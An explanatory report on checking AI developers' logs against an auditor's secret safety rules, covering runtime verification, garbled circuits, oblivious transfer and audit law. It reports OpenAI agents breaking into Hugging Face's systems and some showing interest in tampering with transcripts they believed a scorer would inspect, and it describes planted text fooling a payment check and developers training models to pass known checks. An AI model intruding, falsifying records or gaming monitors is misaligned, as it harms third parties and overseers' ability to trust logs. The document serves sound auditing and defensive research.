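# Verifying AI developer logs against confidential safety specifications without disclosing either

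## What is checked, and why do both sides want secrecy?

Private log verification is the problem of checking a record of behaviour against a set of rules when one organisation holds the record, another holds the rules, and each wants to keep its own material secret. For AI, the developer runs the system and holds its logs, and an independent auditor holds the specification, the set of rules that the logged behaviour must satisfy. The auditor wants to know whether the system followed the rules, and the developer is willing to reveal that but as little else as possible.

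The tools come from two older fields. Runtime verification checks what a system does while it runs, rather than proving properties of every state it could reach. Secure computation, which cryptographers have studied since the 1980s, lets parties compute a result from private inputs and learn only that result. Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini (2025) combined the two in *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification*. Their protocols, designed with banks, hospitals and metro systems in mind, let an auditor check a running system repeatedly while the system's data stay secret. The auditor can keep the specification secret too. Researchers have measured protocols of this kind on door counters, software locks and blood-sugar readings, so any claim about how they would work on an AI developer's logs is an inference from those results.

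### What the logs contain and why developers guard them

A log is the time-ordered record of what a model or agent received, produced and did. A chatbot's log contains the user's prompt, any standing instructions from the developer, and the reply. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself over many steps. Its log can also contain the reasoning text it writes before it acts (its "chain of thought"), every call to a tool such as a command line or a web browser, whatever the tool returned, and the approvals that a person or another program gave. An event is a log entry in the fixed format that a check can read.

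These records are large and untidy. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, each recording one agent's run. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They had rough start and end times but no times for individual actions, so even putting the records in time order can take some work.

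Logs can hold users' confidential information, because users type medical questions, contracts and unreleased code into prompts, and transcripts keep all of it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that AI firms resist giving auditors access because of personal and private information and trade secrets. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that privacy law also limits access to some datasets and that export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

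The trade-secret worry has some substance. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders with only ordinary query access to a model have reverse-engineered some of its characteristics, extracted training data, and distilled it (trained a rival on its answers). Raw reasoning from an unreleased model would presumably be even more useful for such purposes. In METR's case, OpenAI made very specific redactions on intellectual property grounds. It removed some figures about the scale of the data, some context about how the main model was trained and used, and half of the nickname that one agent had given itself.

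Security is another reason for secrecy. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which Google supported, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories, including accidental exposure, compromised credentials and help with bypassing a model's safeguards. Their taxonomy is mostly about access to models, but these three dangers apply about equally to logs. A log of an agent's work on a company network may well contain passwords, internal addresses and a list of which tricks worked. Hurel and colleagues describe a standoff in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators then lack the information they need to do their job.

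### Why an auditor might hide its rules

The auditor's wish for secrecy is less familiar, and Henzinger and colleagues explain it using the example of English hospitals. The National Health Service tied hospital funding to performance metrics, and many hospitals reorganised around them. At the Mid-Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, financial targets led to the neglect of patients. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Henzinger and colleagues conclude that a monitor sometimes has to keep the measure secret from those being measured.

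Suppose an auditor's rule flags any agent whose reasoning mentions avoiding a reviewer. A developer that knows the rule can train the model until the flag stops appearing. The auditor then can't tell whether the model has stopped avoiding reviewers or has only stopped writing about it. The developer may do this unintentionally, since an engineer who sees a failing check will naturally try to make it pass.

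Models can also target a check on their own. METR found that agents at OpenAI had read a published paper about their test and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would inspect their transcripts. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset then showed clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. Falsified records are a hard problem, separate from that of secret rules. This is one episode at one company, but it is closer to the subject of this report than evidence from hospitals.

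The case for secrecy is strong when a rule only approximates what people care about. The hospital targets were proxies of this kind, because the funders wanted good care but measured something else. The case is weak when the rule directly states what people care about, as "no agent may copy the model's weights to an outside server" nearly does. If a developer trains its system until no agent ever does this, everybody should be pleased. Log checks tend to be more like the hospital targets, because even a perfect rule can only be checked against the record of an act.

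There is also a good case for publishing the rules. A developer cannot deliberately comply with a rule it has never seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether a secret rule is sensible, badly drafted or aimed at one company. If an auditor reports a violation of an unpublished rule, outsiders have only the auditor's reputation to rely on. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, and companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors, but they also want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming.

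An obvious compromise is to publish the duty ("agents must not act outside their authorised scope") but keep secret the patterns that an auditor searches for in the log. Henzinger and colleagues leave open whether the specification should be public or hidden, and give a protocol for each case. If it is public, both parties know the rules, so the developer knows which parts of its system the check covers, which it would not know if the specification were hidden.

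### How outsiders read logs today

The best-documented inspection of an AI developer's logs so far used no cryptography to protect either side. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour.

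The three worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI supplied a broader one of 1,196 transcripts on the third visit, which partly overlapped with the first. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask OpenAI for more data but could not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the main model involved.

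Three people could not read a thousand transcripts of that length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They spent about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI on the work, or around $300 per transcript excluding the message dump. METR says the agents were often unreliable and it could check only some of their work. It also says it could not rule out that the agents had deceived it.

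METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions beforehand, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The work did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. METR was free to describe the scope and terms of the work in broad outline, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the published report. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 snippets of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty into the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions.

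Critics have objected more to these terms than to the findings. Goyal and colleagues note that this was the only external investigation of the breach and list its limits: three people, six days, seven agreed questions, no access to the main model, and a company veto over non-public information. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal window as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. Forlini also noted that the exact prompt OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, one of the most basic items in a log, was missing from the company's own report.

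METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent and credits OpenAI with being forthcoming and inviting the team back twice. But METR also writes in a footnote that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor that depends on invitations has to consider how its report will affect future ones.

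Earlier reviews were similar. METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement when it examined the methodology of OpenAI's safety experiments on an open-weight model, and it had to submit its text to OpenAI for approval. Anthropic handled a pilot risk report slightly differently. It showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR (2025) commented publicly on the redactions, which at least gives readers an outside opinion on what is missing.

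Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argues in the institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash* that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. If she is right, a legal right of entry and a confidentiality duty would protect the developer's secrets without cryptography. Her argument is reasonable for a yearly inspection but weaker for a check that has to run every day over everyone's conversations. It also doesn't address the auditor's secrets. In the METR review, OpenAI knew all seven questions in advance, and the reviewers' analysis ran on OpenAI's own model, with credits and rate limits that OpenAI controlled.

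### What the law and the auditors ask for

Illinois will soon require audits of this general kind under SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. California and New York have broadly similar AI laws, but only the Illinois law requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. These developers have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend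 on the result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which presumably include logs, though the audit provisions do not name them.

In return, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to work on its premises and maintain confidentiality. The Act thus makes mandatory the kind of arrangement that METR had by invitation. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

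All of these protections benefit the developer. The Act has no provision for keeping an auditor's tests secret from the company, and it leans somewhat towards disclosure, since the report must describe the audit's methodology and the developer keeps an unredacted copy. The main standard is also public, because from 2028 each large developer must publish its own safety framework and comply with it. An auditor could probably still run a hidden specification as one test among several and describe it in general terms, but no one has yet had reason to settle how general those terms could be.

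Brundage and colleagues ask for a good deal more than Illinois does. Their lead author heads AVERI, an institute that promotes and carries out audits of AI companies, so they have a stake in the matter. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, and the demand for logs grows with each:

- Level 1 lasts a few weeks to a few months and relies mainly on querying the model, with its chain of thought visible. The auditor takes most of what the company says on trust.
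- Level 2 takes months and adds samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions, and staff interviews.
- Level 3 runs for years, with detailed logs whose origin the auditor can verify cryptographically, and with continuous automated monitoring.
- Level 4 is continuous, needs tamper-evident logging across the company's whole infrastructure, and should hold up even against a company that is trying hard to cheat.

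They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but guessed that heavy investment might make level 3 feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. Their very uncertain cost estimates range from $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1 to several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. The METR review does not fit neatly into any level, because METR had the kind of logs that belong to level 2 but less time than level 1 calls for.

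Brundage and colleagues also say that secure test environments should stop the company from observing the auditor's tests. This means each side needs to keep something secret from the other. There is an early solution for testing models, though not yet for checking logs. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an August 2026 pilot in which AVERI tested a Google model without Google seeing the questions or AVERI seeing the model's weights.

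### The ideal referee

Suppose the developer and the auditor both completely trusted the same third party. The developer would give this person the log, and the auditor would provide the specification. The third party would run the check in private, tell the auditor whether the log broke a rule, and reveal nothing else. Cryptographers use this imaginary third party as their standard, and Henzinger and colleagues spell out what it does.

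They treat the specification as a small machine with a memory. The check proceeds in rounds, each covering one event or one batch of events. Write eᵣ for what the developer hands over in round r, and sᵣ for the contents of the machine's memory at that moment. Two functions then make up the specification:

flag(eᵣ, sᵣ) = 1 if the log up to round r has broken a rule, and 0 if it has not

nextstate(eᵣ, sᵣ) = sᵣ₊₁, the memory for the following round

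Suppose the rule is that no agent may delete a customer's file until a person has approved the deletion. The memory only needs to record whether an approval has arrived. An approval event switches it on, and a deletion event that arrives while it is still off raises the flag. In each round the referee computes the flag, sends that single bit to the auditor, and updates the memory, which it shows to neither side. The auditor doesn't see the events either. If the specification is hidden, the developer sees neither function. If it is open, both sides know the functions, and the auditor supplies only the starting state of the memory.

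Each round of the check reveals one bit, so repeated rounds can reveal more. For example, an auditor who runs the check daily also learns on which day the logs first failed it.

A protocol aims to achieve the same result through messages between the two parties, without a referee. Henzinger and colleagues require it to be correct and secure. It is correct if the auditor's output matches what the referee would have said, except with a probability that shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of n, where n is a security setting that the parties choose. Security needs a more indirect definition, because "the auditor learns nothing else" is hard to test directly.

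Collect everything the auditor has at the end of a real run: its own input, its random choices, and every message it received. This is the auditor's view. Now imagine a program, the simulator, that has never touched the log. It gets only what the auditor would have got from the referee, namely the auditor's own specification and the flags, and it has to forge a view:

simulator(specification, flags) ≈ view(real run)

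The sign ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the simulator's forgery from the real view. If such a simulator exists, the auditor learns nothing from the real messages beyond the flags, since the auditor could have made up equally good messages without the real ones. Likewise, the developer learns nothing about the hidden rules if a second simulator can forge the developer's view from the log alone. Because ≈ covers only efficient programs, the guarantee holds only against parties with realistic computing power. It also rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard.

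A protocol that passes this test is as good as the referee, but it also shares the referee's limitations. The referee accepts whatever log it receives, so it treats a doctored log the same way as a true one. The flags may also reveal confidential information. A proof of security can't remove either problem, because both exist even in the ideal case.

### How badly the parties may behave

The proofs also depend on what kind of cheating they allow for. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but studies the messages afterwards to learn anything extra it can. A malicious party may depart from the protocol or feed it false data. For example, it might send a malformed message to see how the other side reacts, or encrypt something other than what the protocol specifies.

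Henzinger and colleagues assume that both sides are semi-honest, and state that their protocols do not extend to a malicious developer. This is close to what ordinary auditing assumes. At level 2 of the scheme from Brundage and colleagues, auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them, and look for negligence and for gaps between policy and practice. A semi-honest protocol would suit that kind of audit, but not levels 3 and 4, where auditors look for deliberate concealment. Even a protocol that withstands malicious parties would accept a false log, because it only prevents what the referee would have prevented.

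Before trusting a method, a reader should ask who sees the log, who sees the specification, who learns the result, and whom everyone has to trust. Here are the answers for the METR review and for the ideal referee with a hidden specification.

| Question | METR and Redwood review, 2026 | Ideal referee |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the log? | The developer and the reviewers, for the transcripts supplied | The developer and the referee |
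| Who sees the specification? | Both sides, who agreed the questions beforehand | The auditor and the referee |
| Who learns the result? | The developer, then the public after redactions | The auditor, one bit per round |
| Whom must everyone trust? | The developer to supply the right transcripts, the reviewers to keep confidences, the AI agents to read accurately | The referee with everything, the developer to supply the true log |

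People tend to skip the third question, who learns the result, but it can rule a method out. Henzinger and colleagues discuss two earlier monitoring schemes that resemble theirs in that a server holds the rules and checks data it cannot read. In those schemes, however, only the monitored system receives the result. That suits a customer who rents a monitoring service, but an auditor would have to ask the developer for the result.

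## How does a safety rule become a computation on a log?

The ideal referee computes two functions on events of a fixed format. But a safety rule usually starts as an English sentence, and an AI log is mostly free text, so someone has to translate both before any cryptography can begin. Translating the rule is fairly routine engineering, but translating the log is harder and raises most of the doubts about checking AI systems this way.

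### Checking a single run

Model checking and theorem proving, the two classical ways to verify a program, need its source code or a formal model of it, but runtime verification needs only the events that a running system produces. According to Karimi (2026) in *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification*, a master's thesis based on the paper of the same name by Henzinger and colleagues, runtime verification works even on systems that are too large to model or whose code is unavailable, but it covers only the run it observes. There is little alternative for systems that contain a large language model, because static verification of the whole system is currently impractical, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking.

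An online check processes each event as it arrives and may make the system wait for a verdict. An offline check reads a saved log afterwards, so it disturbs the system less but finds violations later. An audit of a developer's logs would normally be offline.

Runtime checks suit safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. If a log violates such a property, it has a finite prefix that no continuation could make satisfy the property. For example, an agent that deletes a file without approval can't undo the violation by asking for approval later.

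No prefix of a log can break a rule that only requires something to happen eventually. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), which presents a system for checking the tool calls of language-model agents, gives the example that an agent must eventually close every file it opens. The agent might still close the file at the next step, so the system checks such rules only when the run is over. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses three verdicts for the same reason: violated, satisfied, and neither yet. An auditor can often avoid the problem by adding a deadline, such as "within 50 events", which turns the rule into a safety property.

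### A worked example

Suppose the rule is that after an agent reads a restricted file, it may not send anything outside until a human approves. Each event carries three bits. The bit r is 1 if the agent read a restricted file, a is 1 if a human gave approval, and s is 1 if the agent sent something outside. The memory is a single bit, m, which starts at 0 and means "the agent has read a restricted file and nobody has approved since". For each event, the check computes:

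m′ = (m OR r) AND NOT a

flag = s AND m′

The first line is the next-state function, and m′ becomes m for the following event. Here is the check on a log of five events:

| Event | What happened | r, a, s | m | m′ | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent sends a message outside | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The agent reads a restricted file | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | A human approves | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
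| 4 | The agent reads a restricted file | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | The agent sends a message outside | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the fifth event raises the flag. Its bits are the same as the first event's, so a check applied to each event separately would give both the same result.

The formulas also define cases that the English sentence leaves ambiguous. If an agent reads a restricted file and sends a message in the same event, the check raises a flag, because the second line uses m′ rather than m. If an approval and a message share an event, the check treats the approval as having come first. An approval given before a read doesn't clear that read, and a single approval clears all earlier reads, regardless of which file the human had in mind.

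A harmless sixth event would reset the flag to 0, even though the log has already broken the rule. *Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by ending the check at the first flag. A second memory bit that stays at 1 after a violation would also work.

The protocols need the formulas as a circuit of logic gates. When the specification is hidden, Henzinger and colleagues build the whole circuit from NAND gates, which output 0 if both inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise. Using a single type of gate means that the gate types give nothing away about the rule. The restricted-file rule takes eight of them if built directly:

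- NOT m, NOT r and NOT a take one gate each, because a NAND gate with the same bit on both inputs reverses that bit.
- m OR r takes one gate, the NAND of NOT m and NOT r.
- Combining this with NOT a takes two gates, a NAND and then a reversal, and gives m′.
- Combining m′ with s takes another two and gives the flag.

Henzinger and colleagues also require that a circuit's output wires feed no other gate. Here m′ is both an output and an input to the flag's computation, so their rule would add a ninth gate to produce a second copy of m′. With ordinary AND, OR and NOT gates, four would be enough. In their experiments, allowing all the basic gate types also roughly halved the average circuit size.

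### Why the notation matters

People usually write formal rules in a more readable notation rather than as gates. The simplest is the finite automaton, a list of states with an arrow out of each state for every possible event. The restricted-file rule needs one state for each value of m and a third for "violated". This automaton is easy to draw and check by eye, but an automaton needs a separate state for every possible content of the memory.

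Temporal logic is closer to English. It adds words such as "always", "eventually", "until" and "since" to ordinary logic. In this notation, the restricted-file rule raises its flag when the following is true:

s AND ((NOT a) SINCE (r AND NOT a))

Richer versions of the logic can handle data and clock time. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote a rule that allows an export only if somebody consented less than 24 hours earlier. On a synthetic log, the same export passed 12 hours after consent and failed 48 hours after. Plain past-time logic can't express a limit on a rate over a rolling window, as *SoK* points out, so a rule such as "at most 2% of requests may skip review" needs a version that can count. Signal temporal logic handles measurements that vary over time, but its formulas have no finite-automaton form, according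 to Koll, Hang and colleagues (2025) in *Monitoring in the Dark*. They built a single circuit that takes as input any formula up to a set depth.

Translating a rule from English into temporal logic can introduce errors. *LTLGuard* (2026) tested small language models as translators. Mistral-7B produced a correct formula 7.1% of the time unaided and 40% at best with various aids, while the larger Mistral-Nemo-12B rose from 31.4% to 67.1%. Stronger models would presumably do better, but an auditor with a secret rule may not want to type it into a model that an AI developer runs. For now, it is probably wise to have a person check every formula. Alamdari and colleagues translated most of their rules by hand.

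Register automata can also store, update and compare numbers. Henzinger and colleagues write their rules as register automata in a hardware description language, and a standard design program converts them to circuits. Their door-counter rule concerns an office building with two types of employee, A and B. In each round, the automaton receives the number of people of each type who have entered and left through each door, and it raises the flag if the building ever contains fewer A's than B's.

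The size of this rule depends heavily on the notation. The memory holds two 16-bit counts, which together can take 2³² values, or about 4.3 billion. An automaton needs at least that many states, but a circuit only has to add and compare the bits of the two numbers, which takes 7,127 gates. The table gives this and other sizes from Henzinger and colleagues, who compared their circuits with an earlier encrypted scheme that works on automata. It also includes the restricted-file rule for scale.

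| Rule | Automaton states | NAND gates |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted file | 3 | 8 |
| Count the 1s in the input, modulo 500 | 500 | 146 |
| A blood-sugar rule | 11,126 or 2,885,376, depending on the method | 118 |
| Door counter | at least 2³² | 7,127 |
| No lock opened or closed twice in a row | at least 2³⁰⁰ | 5,700 |

They estimate by extrapolation that the automaton-based scheme would take about ten hours to check one event against the door-counter rule. But that scheme is faster than theirs on the modulo-500 rule, so automata are worth using when a rule needs little memory.

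Rules for AI agents could easily require too many states for an automaton to be practical. Suppose the restricted-file rule is tightened so that each approval covers only one named file, and there are 300 restricted files. The memory then needs 300 bits, so the automaton needs at least 2³⁰⁰ states, as in the lock example. A circuit built as above would need around 3,000 gates if each event had a read bit and an approval bit for every file. However, a circuit has a fixed amount of memory, and agents create new files and contact new people all the time. The auditor would have to set a maximum number of files and contacts in advance and decide what happens when a log exceeds it. Rules that involve arithmetic are also awkward to check. Karimi and colleagues give the example of keeping a running total of x² + y below 100, which mixes multiplication, addition and comparison. They handle it efficiently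 by switching between different ways of representing the secret numbers.

### Turning a transcript into events

So far we have taken the bits r, a and s as given. In a real transcript, someone has to work them out from tool calls, messages and reasoning text. In the most informative attempt, Kekatos and colleagues fed recorded runs from public test sets for agent security through an existing monitoring program, without running any agents themselves.

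Their software sorted tool calls by the words in each tool's name. For example, one record contains four calls: search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The first two only read data, so they produce no event. The software classifies the third as an approval and the fourth as a destructive action. Because the approval comes first, it finds no violation. The team used five such rules, which required approval before deleting things, disabling protections, paying money, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings.

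At least one rule fired on 71.8% of 483 attacks in STAC, a test set in which individually harmless tool calls together cause harm. In AgentDojo, which tests whether planted text can hijack an agent, the rules fired on 70.1% of successful attacks against GPT-4o. But they also fired on 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider this accurate enough for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions. False alarms would be a bigger problem in a private check, because an auditor who receives only a single bit can't inspect the run to identify them.

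The fault lay in the test data rather than the logic. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs examined contains an approval, and none could, because the user sends only one message, at the start. In the worked example, this means a is always 0, so "no payment without approval" becomes "no payment", a rule that honest agents also break. A simple list of risky tool names would have given the same verdicts.

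In 52.5% of 1,980 runs of τ-bench, a test set of airline and retail tasks where the user keeps talking to the agent, the user gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. This permission appears only in the chat text, and none of the 26 tools records an approval, so a program that checked only tool names would miss every instance.

Kekatos and colleagues therefore propose that each event record twelve things: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, the state before and after the action, and how far the source can be trusted. They argue that this adds little overhead, because the software running the agent has all of this information at the time of the call. Developers' internal logs may be better than these public test sets, but the OpenAI transcripts that METR read also lacked times for individual actions.

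### Who supplies the labels?

The developer's own software is the simplest source of the information a rule checks. The file system marks which files are restricted, and a network gateway detects when data leave. Elkoussy and Perez record each step as a tool name, its arguments, its result and its position in the run. Their rules on order and counts then give the same verdict every time for the same log, without using a model. The auditor has to trust that the software records every call and classifies it correctly.

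It is easy to make honest mistakes when turning a safety rule into a computation. Kekatos and colleagues at first searched tool names for "ack" as a sign of approval, but the search also matched unrelated tools for the chat program Slack. Fixing this and one similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. The corrected version still matched human labels exactly on only 47 of 54 tool names.

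Outsiders can also plant false labels by writing text that the agent reads. Kekatos and colleagues tested a more precise rule, which flags a payment only if the payee has never appeared in earlier account data. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, this cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but also cut detection from 79.2% to 70%. A single planted line, formatted like an account record, made the check treat the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the runs it had flagged. The team then counted a payee as known only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had made. This stopped all the planted lines they tried without reducing detection, though an attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still evade the check.

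A classifier, a model trained to sort text into fixed categories, can supply labels that no tool call contains, such as whether an outgoing message includes personal data. It has to run where the text is readable, normally on the developer's systems. The auditor must then trust the developer to run the agreed version on the real text, and both sides need to know how often the classifier is wrong. If the auditor supplies the classifier, the developer can test it on examples and work out what the auditor is looking for.

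Language models are the most flexible labellers. Alamdari and colleagues gave six of them the logs of agents in three text-based environments and asked which basic facts were true at each step. Accuracy was 98% or 99% in a science game and 87% to 99% in a cooking game, but only 77% to 79% in a package-delivery task. In that task, the largest models did hardly better than the small Qwen-7B. All six models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

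A formal monitor then tracked the order of events. Even with small labellers, this combination did better than much larger models that judged the whole log alone, partly because models make more mistakes when relevant events are far apart. In a separate test on artificial logs, smaller models' accuracy began to drop when about ten steps separated two events. The comparison somewhat favours the monitor, because Alamdari and colleagues defined the correct answers by running the same monitor on perfect labels.

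The proof that the monitor's verdicts are sound also assumes perfect labels. At 99% accuracy, a log of a thousand labels would contain about ten errors, and if a rule has memory, a single error can affect later verdicts. If the labeller misses the read at event 4 of the worked example, the memory stays at 0 and the monitor misses the violation at event 5. If it wrongly labels a casual "sounds good" as an approval, every outside message passes until the next restricted read.

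Using a language model as the labeller creates the same trust problems for both sides as using a classifier, and adds the risk that text in the log manipulates the model. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on verifying agents' plans with temporal logic, notes that models acting as judges are vulnerable to such attacks.

### Rules that need judgement

A program can check some rules by counting log entries and comparing their order, provided that the log records the relevant events. Examples include rules against making more than ten payments, calling a forbidden tool or acting before an approval. Rules against deceiving someone or giving harmful advice depend on what the text means.

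Kekatos and colleagues tested how well purely formal rules handle the second group. They applied their five rules to R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records in which most of the unsafe cases involve harms such as privacy leaks, misinformation and bad advice. The rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, and 16.3% of the safe ones. About 29% of the STAC attacks were likewise harmful only because of the content of the text.

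The past year has produced plenty of work on rules for agents, mostly formal ones. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that blocks any tool call that would break a rule about order, and proves that a run that has complied so far will still comply after each permitted call. Such a system needs access to the rules, so it can't enforce an auditor's secret ones. TemporalGuard goes a little further by applying temporal rules to conversations. According to *SoK*, it first turns each message into true-or-false statements, so any judgement about meaning happens in that step and the logic handles only the order.

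A formal rule can sometimes stand in for a judgement. Elkoussy and Perez check whether every file path, identifier and number in an agent's answer appeared earlier in the output of some tool. This catches answers that the agent made up or recalled from training, without anyone judging whether the agent was honest. However, an agent could pass this check and still mislead the reader.

Proxies are also the rules that a developer could most easily train a model to satisfy. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model using their own compliance score as a reward, and compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points on task types not seen in training. Accuracy also rose, by 38 points, so the training helped in this case. The same method would be just as effective at raising compliance with a rule that only approximates what the auditor cares about.

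An auditor can keep a rule about order or counts secret by asking the developer for general events, such as all tool calls with their arguments, and combining them privately. In Henzinger and colleagues' door-counter example, adding data from internal doors that the rule ignored left the circuit the same size and made each round only slightly longer. The same would probably hold for AI logs with many unused fields. But an auditor who asks for a bit meaning "the agent misled its reviewer" reveals what the rule is about. The auditor could hide that request among many other labels, which would mean more labelling work and more errors, or find a way to run the labeller where the developer can't see it.

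## How can two parties check a log and reveal only pass or fail?

Once a rule is a circuit and each event is a string of bits, the developer and the auditor can run the check without a third party. The developer encrypts the circuit and the event and sends both to the auditor, who works through the encrypted gates and obtains the pass-or-fail flag but no other value. Cryptographers call this a garbled circuit and credit it to Andrew Yao's work in the 1980s. Henzinger and colleagues adapted it to repeat the check for every event. They have one protocol for a specification that both sides know and another for one that only the auditor knows.

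### Garbling a single gate

The restricted-file rule starts by computing m OR r, where m is the memory bit and r is 1 if the agent has just read a restricted file. The developer knows r, and the auditor supplies the starting value of m.

To garble this gate, the developer makes up six long random strings, called labels, two for each wire. M₀ stands for "m is 0" and M₁ for "m is 1". R₀ and R₁ do the same for r, and P₀ and P₁ for the gate's output. The developer then encrypts the correct output label under each pair of input labels:

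| m | r | m OR r | Label inside the encrypted row | Labels that open the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | P₀ | M₀ and R₀ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | P₁ | M₀ and R₁ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | P₁ | M₁ and R₀ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | P₁ | M₁ and R₁ |

The developer shuffles the four encrypted rows and sends only those to the auditor. Suppose m is 0 and the event is a read, so r is 1, and suppose the auditor already has the labels M₀ and R₁. These labels decrypt only one row, which contains P₁. The auditor can't decrypt the other three rows because each requires M₁, R₀ or both. The auditor also doesn't learn that the output is 1, because P₁ is a random string that looks no different from P₀.

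In Henzinger and colleagues' prototype, the developer encrypts each row by running its two input labels through SHAKE-256, a standard hash function that turns any input into random-looking bits. These bits mask the output label and a fixed run of ones that follows it. The auditor tries its labels on all four rows and keeps the result that ends in the run of ones. If the run is 100 bits long, a wrong row has about a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of passing this test.

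### Getting the auditor's bit into the circuit

The developer can send R₁, since a random string reveals nothing about r. M₀ is harder to deliver because the auditor can't ask for it by name without revealing that m is 0. If the developer sent both M₀ and M₁, the auditor could open two rows and work out r by checking whether they contained the same label.

Oblivious transfer solves this problem. The auditor receives one of two strings, the developer doesn't find out which, and the auditor learns nothing about the other string. The prototype uses a version that Mihir Bellare and Silvio Micali published in 1989. It works with remainders after division by a large prime. There it is easy to compute gᵏ from a public number g and an exponent k, but nobody is known to have a practical way to recover k from gᵏ with an ordinary computer if the prime is large enough. The steps are:

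1. The developer sends a random number C.
2. The auditor picks a secret exponent k and makes two keys, gᵏ and C/gᵏ. If it wants M₀, it puts gᵏ first, and if it wants M₁, it puts gᵏ second. It sends the first key, and the developer works out the other, because the two multiply to C.
3. The developer encrypts M₀ under the first key and M₁ under the second, and sends both.
4. The auditor uses k to decrypt the label it wants. To decrypt the other, it would need the exponent behind C/gᵏ, which it doesn't know and can't feasibly compute.

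Both keys look equally random to the developer, so their order gives nothing away.

### Repeating the check without revealing the memory

The auditor works through a whole circuit in the same way as one gate, from the inputs to the flag, using the label it finds in each gate as an input label for the next. The developer reveals the meanings of only the flag's labels.

A log check also needs memory, which an ordinary garbled circuit lacks. If the two sides started afresh for every event, each event would need another oblivious transfer, which takes at least three messages. The auditor would also have to know the memory bits to ask for their labels. In the worked example, the memory bit shows whether an agent has read a restricted file without approval, and the auditor isn't supposed to learn this unless the agent breaks the rule.

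Henzinger and colleagues avoid both problems by carrying the memory's labels from one circuit to the next. In their open-specification protocol, the parties use oblivious transfer only at the start, once for each bit of memory. For every event after that, the developer makes new labels for all wires except the memory inputs, which keep the labels from the previous circuit's memory outputs. The developer then sends one message with the garbled gates, the labels for the bits of its event, and the two flag labels with their meanings.

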